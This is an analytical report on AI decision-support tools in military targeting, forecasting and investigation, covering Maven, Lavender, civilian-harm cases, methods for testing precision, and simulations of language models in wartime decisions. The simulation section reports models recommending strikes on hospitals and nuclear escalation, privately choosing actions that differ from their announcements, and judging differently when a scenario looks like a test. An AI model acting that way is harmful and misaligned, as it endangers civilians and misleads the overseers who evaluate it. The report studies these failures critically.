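# AI tools for targeting, forecasting and investigation in national security: risks from exposed, manipulated and unchecked outputs

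## What the tools do and how their outputs can cause harm

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse more data than their staff can read and to produce target lists, probabilities, names and written reports that officers can act on. Specialists call most of this software AI decision-support systems, because it offers assessments or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. The United States relied heavily on one such system in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also count Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender among these systems, and note that China is experimenting with its own.

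Some of the tools detect and rank targets. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. US forces use it to combine intelligence, manage targets and plan strikes. A commander can have it list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance, as Klare explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

Other tools estimate the probability of an event. From 2007, the US military's research agency, DARPA, funded the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which estimated how likely each country was to have a rebellion, an insurgency or an international crisis. The output is a bare number. If a forecast of 20 per cent is sound, the event should happen in about one case in five, so a single outcome can't prove the forecast wrong.

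Other tools identify people, for instance by matching a face in a photograph against a stored gallery, and others draft intelligence reports. Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (software that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it), did this kind of drafting work on the Pentagon's classified networks. Scientific American describes the work as turning large amounts of unstructured information into readable intelligence. The resulting reports can contain errors in fluent sentences whose sources nobody has checked.

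### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence from setting objectives, through finding, checking and approving targets, to striking them and assessing the result. Soldiers also speak of the "kill chain", which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* defines as the sequence for engaging a target, from detection to assessment of the outcome. The US version of the targeting cycle for air power has overlapping stages and takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the day on which aircraft fly.

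| Stage | Hours before the strike day | What people do | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Commanders turn strategy into directions for the air campaign | Least of all, since this is mainly strategic planning |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Staff find possible targets, vet the intelligence behind them and rank them | Detecting objects in imagery, building and sorting lists, keeping one shared copy of the data |
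| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Planners match each target to a weapon, an aircraft and a crew | Suggesting pairings and schedules, much as delivery firms plan routes |
| Orders | 18 to 12 | Staff write out missions, callsigns, radio frequencies and refuelling plans | Drafting the documents |
| Execution | The day itself | Crews fly and commanders adapt | Keeping a live map of both sides |
| Assessment | During and after | Analysts judge the damage | Reading damage reports and proposing new targets |

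Some of what the right-hand column lists does not exist yet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no system that manages the whole air cycle, and report that staff have recently done most target nomination in spreadsheets and slides, which different headquarters struggle to keep synchronized. Maven already covers several of the stages, though. A Pentagon official quoted by Klare said that in the Iran campaign it identified the unit best placed to hit a target and suggested which munitions to use.

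Mistakes matter most at the nomination stage. Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, belongs at this stage. Once a site is on the list, planners assign it a weapon, an aircraft and a callsign, and from then on they mostly ask how to hit it and much less often whether it is the right place.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems could already do this in the 1980s, engaging incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators enabled that mode. With Maven, a person has to order the strike. Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude also had no connection to anything that could fire, and that it sat on top of existing software.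 David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

Recommending a strike is different from carrying one out, but a single human decision may be all that separates them. In the Army's use of Maven, the software sends target data and firing orders directly to artillery units as soon as a person approves. The value of that approval depends on what the person knew and how long they had to decide.

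In Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These averages don't show how long anyone looked at a given target, since many teams work in parallel and staffs prepare many targets long in advance. But at this pace, it is unsafe to assume that whoever approved a target also checked it.

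### How the Maven Smart System works

The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank that had access to unpublished Palantir documents. "Maven" alone refers to a wider Pentagon programme, which also produces software for recognising targets. The Smart System is the platform that brings the results together.

It begins with data feeds, which include drone video, satellite images, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a lot since. Many of these feeds used to be in incompatible formats on separate terminals, and analysts worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that his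 people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Computer-vision models then label objects in the satellite and drone feeds. On the user's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the force must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels.

The language models sit above this, in a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions in ordinary English, query documents they have uploaded, or build an assistant for a recurring job. One function helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with which ally. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An unnamed official told her that language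 models add a fivefold gain in targeting speed to the tenfold gain from computer vision, though this is the official's estimate and not a published measurement.

Finally, the user selects a detection, sees which aircraft or batteries could reach it, compares them by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. All of this happens in one interface, whereas the same work used to take eight or nine systems.

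When the layers are stacked, errors in one can pass into the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, describes such set-ups in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as different algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws, which feed into one another. For example, if a vision model mistakes a water tanker for a fuel truck, a language model that summarises a week of detections will count the fuel truck, and an officer who reads only the summary won't see the picture that would have revealed the mistake.

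### From drone footage to the Iran war

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage by machine. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards. The software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-casualty monitor Airwars, which bases the date on Manson's reporting.

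The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting. A five-year contract in 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US operations, as Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. The Iran war followed, and by September the number had passed 100,000, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon's deputy secretary had ordered in March that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a settled place in the budget, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its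 commands, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

Most accounts of Maven cite a comparison from the XVIII Airborne Corps' exercises, in which a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of the equivalent cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory did the analysis, which makes it more credible than a vendor's claim. But it compares an exercise with a war, and networks and sensors also improved in the roughly twenty years between them. The ratio also doesn't measure how many targets were wrong. A later goal for the exercises was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. If 20 people shared that load equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

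The language models in Maven have changed since the war began. Maven still used Claude at that point, although the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in dispute. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He named OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as the ones Maven's users had tried, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Google also has an agreement to supply classified networks, but Michael did not mention its Gemini model as part of Maven.

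Belfiore reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026) that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. Palantir is a supplier, so his account is not independent. Earlier in the dispute, people familiar with the matter told Jeans and Stone of Reuters that many of Maven's prompts and workflows relied on Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. The Maven of late 2026 therefore differs to some extent from the version US forces used in the first days of the war, and an evaluation of the older version may not hold for it.

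### The case for the tools

The argument for using these tools to speed up targeting starts with those 72 hours. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two CSET authors saw its commander, General Tommy Franks, repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Unexpected targets can be hit faster, but commanders reserve only a few aircraft for this. In Iran, US officials credited Maven's speed with disabling Iranian forces faster than they could recover.

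Coverage is, to my mind, the stronger argument.

In Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it went unseen. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. With this much material, images and video would often go unreviewed without AI tools, even though those tools make mistakes.

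The tools might also protect civilians. A map that shows hospitals beside targets should help. A single shared target list should help too, because mismatched versions of target data can lead to civilian deaths or strikes on friendly troops, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn. Users could spend the time they save on gathering data on checking it. Palantir now puts civilian protection at the centre of its message in Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

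The evidence for this benefit is poor so far. Shabibi found no sign that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after its introduction. The software may not have caused the rise, because the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. A case from Syria shows more clearly how such a tool could lead to harm. It can detect more vehicles, but someone still has to establish who is in them. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm.

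### Dual-use outputs and three ways they fail

"Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications. This report uses it more narrowly, to mean that an output is useful to whoever holds it. A ranked list of enemy radars helps a commander decide what to strike, but the enemy can use the same list to learn which radars to move and which ones the commander's side has not found. A forecast that a border post will probably fall can lead the defenders to reinforce it, but it can also encourage the attacker. A report that names a suspected informant is as useful to the people the informant is betraying as it is to its intended readers.

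Harm can occur in three ways. Exposure is the disclosure of a tool's results, queries or underlying data to someone not meant to have them. Manipulation is tampering with the data or the model so that the output is wrong. Reliance without checks is acting on an output that nobody has compared with other evidence.

In an invented example, all three affect one target list. A force's tool ranks four targets for the next day: a radar on a hill, a rocket store, a command post in a farmhouse and a fuel depot. On Monday night the enemy buys the list from a contractor who has a log-in. By morning they have moved the radar and emptied the farmhouse. They leave their second radar in its quarry because they see it isn't on the list.

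The enemy guess that heavy radio traffic revealed the farmhouse, so they put three transmitters behind a working grain mill. On its next run, the tool ranks the mill first, as a new headquarters. That afternoon, an officer with sixty targets to clear before evening approves the target without opening drone video from the same morning, which shows farmers' lorries queuing at the gate. The strike kills people at the mill, while the quarry radar tracks the aircraft.

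The leak did damage because the list was right, so a more accurate tool would not have helped. Better passwords would not have stopped the transmitters, since the enemy could have guessed without seeing the list that radio traffic attracts attention. Checking the video would have saved the people at the mill, whatever had gone wrong before, but only if the officer had the time and the habit of looking. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when they could have known it was wrong, which is called automation bias. Failing to check can cause harm even without an enemy's interference. An old map can be enough, as in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war.

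## Testing a tool before it informs a decision

How much checking a flagged target needs depends on how often the tool's flags are wrong. A test can estimate this if testers count how many of the flags are wrong and try the tool in a place similar to where troops will use it. A supplier's accuracy figure isn't enough, because a tool can be almost 99 per cent accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

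### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

Suppose a tool screens a population for combatants. Its detection rate is the share of combatants it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-combatants it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged people who are combatants. An officer given a list of the flagged people needs to know the precision, because the officer sees only the people on the list.

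Precision depends on the tool and on the base rate, which is the share of the population who are combatants. If 10,000 of 1,000,000 adults are combatants, the base rate is 1 per cent. A tool that finds 90 per cent of the combatants would correctly flag 9,000 people and miss 1,000. If it also flags 1 per cent of the other 990,000 adults, it adds 9,900 people who are not combatants. The list would then have 18,900 names and a precision of 9,000 ÷ 18,900, or 47.6 per cent, so more than half the people on it would not be combatants.

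For any base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the same steps give:

precision = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of the population that the tool flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. The table applies the same tool to different populations.

| Combatants among 1,000,000 adults | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
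|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (50%) | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A unit that tests the tool in an enemy stronghold and then runs it across a whole province should expect much worse lists, even though the software is the same.

Overall accuracy does not show this. In the main example, the tool classifies 989,100 of the million adults correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 98.9 per cent accuracy, even though a program that flagged nobody would score 99 per cent.

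The formula also shows that reducing false positives would raise precision more than finding more combatants. If the tool found every combatant instead of 90 per cent of them, precision would rise only from 47.6 to 50.3 per cent. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 64.5 per cent. A second test would help far more, because nearly half the people on the shortlist are combatants. If a second tool with the same error rates screened the 18,900 names, it would keep 8,100 combatants and only 99 others, a precision of 98.8 per cent. But that holds only if the two tools make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same phone records, the second tool will probably also flag a shopkeeper whom the first flagged for calling a fighter.

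### Running the test

Testers should first write down exactly what the tool is supposed to find. A vehicle, an armed man and a member of an armed group are different things, and a tool can be good at finding vehicles while its users believe it is finding members of an armed group.

They then need examples whose true status is known from other evidence and that the developer didn't use in training. The sample should include plenty of people and objects that are easy to mistake for targets, such as herders who carry rifles or a man who often phones a fighter because they are cousins. Most tools give each case a score and flag those above a threshold that the users choose. A lower threshold flags more combatants and more civilians, so the testers have to set it before they start and the unit has to keep to it afterwards.

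Small samples can make a tool look safer than it is. If a tool is tested on 100 civilians and wrongly flags none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. As a statistical rule of thumb, when a test produces no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, with 95 per cent confidence. At 3 per cent, the tool in the example would produce 29,700 wrong flags, and its precision would drop to 23 per cent.

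Precision also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Equal numbers of combatants and civilians make a convenient sample, on which the tool in the example has a precision of 98.9 per cent. The testers should carry over only the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and recalculate precision using the base rate of combatants in the area where the unit will use the tool. If that rate is not well known, it is better to give the commander a range of precisions than a single figure.

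### Why laboratory results may not hold in the field

A vision model trained on particular pictures of trucks may miss a truck under trees, in snow or from a steeper angle, even if no enemy is trying to deceive it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's reporting on Maven, relays figures from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and at times under 10 per cent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Manson had reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow.

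These accounts don't define accuracy, so the figures could be detection rates or precision. They are also old, and the Pentagon has published nothing comparable for the 2026 version of Maven. But the figures do show how much the same software's performance can drop when the scenery changes.

Although Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. A contractor later helped them find uses for it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but its detections were wrong more than half the time.

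A tool that raises many false alarms can still be worth having. If an analyst checks every box and discards the bad ones, each false alarm takes only a few seconds, and finding the man in the bushes may justify hundreds of them. The same precision would be intolerable if the boxes went straight onto a target list. The test result is therefore valid only for a stated way of working, which can change once the tool is in use. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept."

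Some labels are hard to establish. A second photograph can show whether an object was a tank, but whether a man was a combatant may depend on what he did last month and on whether the analyst counts police officers, cooks or paymasters as members of an armed group. Two careful analysts can disagree, and a tool trained on one analyst's labels will look inaccurate when tested against the other's.

The evidence for judging a tool often gets worse after a strike. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), so there is no current official record to check a tool's flags against. Records of whether a tool was used are missing too. When Airwars asked US Central Command about a strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman, a spokesperson first said there was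 no indication of AI in the targeting process. The spokesperson later said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 in which an official had said AI played a part. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian-harm assessments and says none so far has explored the technology used to choose the target. A force that doesn't record when it used a tool can't calculate the tool's precision in use, however carefully it tested the tool beforehand.

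### Lavender

The best-known error rate for a military tool comes from an April 2024 report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the army's Lavender tool scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 10 per cent of them wrong. The army then allowed wide use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to make sure that the person was a man.

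The 10 per cent is a share of the flagged names, so the tool's precision is 90 per cent. If the tool flagged 37,000 people, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. A false-positive rate of 10 per cent is easily confused with this but would be much worse, because the tool would wrongly flag 100,000 out of a million civilians.

Even the 90 per cent figure is open to doubt. A source told Abraham that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked some wrong names as right. The number of names also changed with the threshold officers set, and precision measured at one threshold doesn't hold at a lower one.

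The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Later accounts don't agree with one another either. Human Rights Watch, reviewing the evidence in September 2024, described Lavender as machine learning that assigns suspicion scores, which fits Abraham's account. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that the military had rules requiring human intelligence to support Lavender's predictions, that it relaxed them when the war began, and that some soldiers attacked without any such support. The rules it described required more than a 20-second review and a check of the target's sex. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* contrasts the army's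 argument that its systems improve precision with Abraham's view that they gave carpet bombing the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign, and adds that AI was not the only cause of the civilian deaths.

A database that merges intelligence about people and presents some of them as likely militants has a precision whether or not it is called AI, so the dispute over what to call Lavender matters less than it seems. The military has not published the sample of several hundred names or the standard it used to check them, so outsiders can't confirm or refute the 10 per cent figure.

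### Maven in Somalia and the Barisha strike

If people outside the military can't see which flags were wrong, they can still compare civilian harm before and after a tool arrives. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which The Intercept published with Airwars in November, does this for Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes since 2007. It compares the two years before Maven's introduction in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny relays the counts, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

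| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the rise in deaths reflects the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

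This division doesn't rule out Maven as a cause, because one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster. But the change in harm per strike is weaker evidence than it looks. The numbers are small enough that the difference between about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five) could easily arise by chance.

The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the standard for strikes, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a bigger role. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm in each, with or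 without Maven. Airwars' figures are also minimum counts of reported deaths in alleged strikes, so changes in the quality of reporting between periods would shift them.

Shabibi acknowledges most of this and concludes that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases. The analysis therefore can't show whether Maven increased or reduced the harm. That would require comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, and only the US military could assemble those records.

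In 2019, during the al-Baghdadi raid, a US strike at Barisha in Syria hit a vehicle that Maven had detected. This is a single case, but it provides details that the Somali totals can't. The vehicle was about 300 metres from al-Baghdadi's compound, and most of the surveillance was on the compound. Barakat, the survivor, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, had finished work at an olive press and bought coffee on the road. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

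A laboratory test that measures only whether the model can find vehicles would count this strike as a correct detection, even if Barakat's account is right. A useful test would also measure the base rate, which here is the share of vehicles moving near a raid at night that belong to fighters.

People who worked on Maven argue the opposite. According to Kraus, one team member argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone feeds. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident, said an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, was more cautious, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI might help militaries improve their record.

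Software could plausibly notice a child whom a tired analyst missed. But the Kabul and friendly-fire arguments both assume that Maven would have given the right answer in strikes where it played no part. A force could test that assumption by running current models on stored video from past mistakes, mixed with video from sound strikes so that the models couldn't score well by flagging every strike.

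### Testing language models that recommend military action

A language model that suggests what to do next needs a different sort of test, because many military decisions have no agreed right answer. Testers can still count clearly wrong answers, such as a recommendation to bomb a hospital, and check whether the model gives the same advice when asked the same question twice.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in simulated conflicts. In each simulation, six invented countries fought an air war over 14 turns, with one model playing all six. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the options were strikes on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Another five were strikes on sites with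 both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target struck | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Mixed-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
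| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Deliberately attacking a civilian object breaks the principle of distinction, the law-of-war rule that forces must direct attacks only at military targets. Every model broke this rule in some runs. LLaMA and Gemini were the only pair whose numbers of civilian strikes differed enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. The region made no clear difference to civilian strikes.

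The percentages look less alarming next to the number of choices. Six countries, each taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns, make up to 252 choices per simulation. If the models had picked from the menu at random, they would have struck about 42 civilian targets per simulation. LLaMA struck 3.47, or about 1.4 per cent of the choices available. But a headquarters that asked for advice hundreds of times a day would soon receive a recommendation that occurs once in a hundred. A buyer should therefore ask for both the rate per recommendation and the rate per campaign.

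Drinkall also gave each strike on a civilian or mixed-use site an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks on similar sites, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. These averages are rough, and Drinkall uses them only to compare models. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a test would miss if it stopped after a single question.

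Drinkall acknowledges that the design pushed the models towards violence. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, and few real military staffs would include a refugee camp among the options. No group of officers played the same game, so the results can't show whether the models were worse than people.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test legal knowledge more directly. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put questions drawn from the US military's law-of-war, rules-of-engagement and ethics documents to 21 models and found wide variation between them. *WARBENCH* (2026) gave models 136 scenarios, and every model failed to comply with the law in some of them. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. A model's refusal rate on military questions was a poor guide to whether it followed the law when it did answer. Commercial models refused every scenario linked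 to the Arab-Israeli conflict, probably because of a filter on a sensitive subject, so a buyer would be wrong to treat such refusals as legal judgement.

### Crisis simulations from 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

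All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulates accidents replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and a wide nuclear campaign in the other. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, since GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so part of the difference may come from the scenarios.

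*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models chose from fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

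GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which explains part of it. If the turns were independent, an event with a 2 per cent chance on each turn would happen at least once in about 27 per cent of such games, still far short of 64 per cent. The rest must come from the set-up. Payne's players faced an opponent, remembered betrayals and could lose, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation on a single page. A figure for how often a model "goes nuclear" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the game.

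The more useful finding for anyone buying such a tool may be that the answers often changed when a question was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and in 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

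Seemingly minor details can also change the results. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when North Korea was the country taking advice and 10 per cent when it was the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English. A model may also answer differently when a scenario looks like a test, the effect named in the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

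Simulations are good for finding failures. If a model recommends bombing a hospital in a simulated conflict, its developers learn that it can do so and can look for the conditions that cause it. Simulations also let testers compare two models under the same conditions. They can't measure how often a staff using the model would strike hospitals, because in a headquarters the model has different instructions and documents, and officers may reject what it proposes. A simulation that finds no failures is also weak evidence that a model is safe, because the testers may not have asked the questions that would expose them.

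Most public tests also examine general-purpose models as their developers sell them. Jensen and colleagues argue that any system in service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, needs a separate evaluation, and that experts should answer the same scenarios to provide a human baseline. Such comparisons are rare. In a 2024 experiment on a US-China crisis, which Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. The models they tested are now obsolete, but a headquarters could repeat the experiment with its own software and officers, asking each question many times, and rerun it whenever the supplier changes the model.

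## Keeping target data current: the Minab school strike

Even a tool that has passed its tests will recommend the wrong building if the record it relies on is out of date. This is probably what happened in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. At about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour into the bombing, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school as parents were arriving to collect their children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) in March that US target data still labelled it a military site. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

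Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy, after identifying victims by name and rebuilding family trees to link siblings and parents. Of the 157, 123 were children, according to a Dailymotion video summarizing an Associated Press report. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

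Most Iranian totals are higher than Airwars' figure, but that figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict them. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites an Iranian state media toll of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. In March, Iranian officials had reported at least 175 dead. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva told Reuters (2026) that 150 students died, a figure that excludes adults.

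### How the record fell behind the site

The building's change of use was visible from above. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), found that the wall between the school and the base was built in 2015 and that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, that the school had three public entrances, and that its walls were now blue and pink. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, also cites an image from two months before the strike.

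| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building stands inside the naval compound | The compound is probably already on file as a military target |
| 2015 to 2016 | A wall divides the two, and the school gets its own entrances | No update |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | No update |
| 2019 | The building is in use as a school | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool |
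| 2022 | New walls separate a clinic from the buildings around it | No update |
| December 2025 | Dozens of children play in the yard | No update |
| 28 February 2026 | Parents are collecting their children | The old military label is still in place |

The school was also easy to find online. Reuters showed in a visual investigation that it had a website and had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, The Business Standard).

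In 2019, an analyst recorded in a digital intelligence tool that the site had changed, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and commanders never received the information. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account. The two reports may rest on the same people, so they may not be independent.

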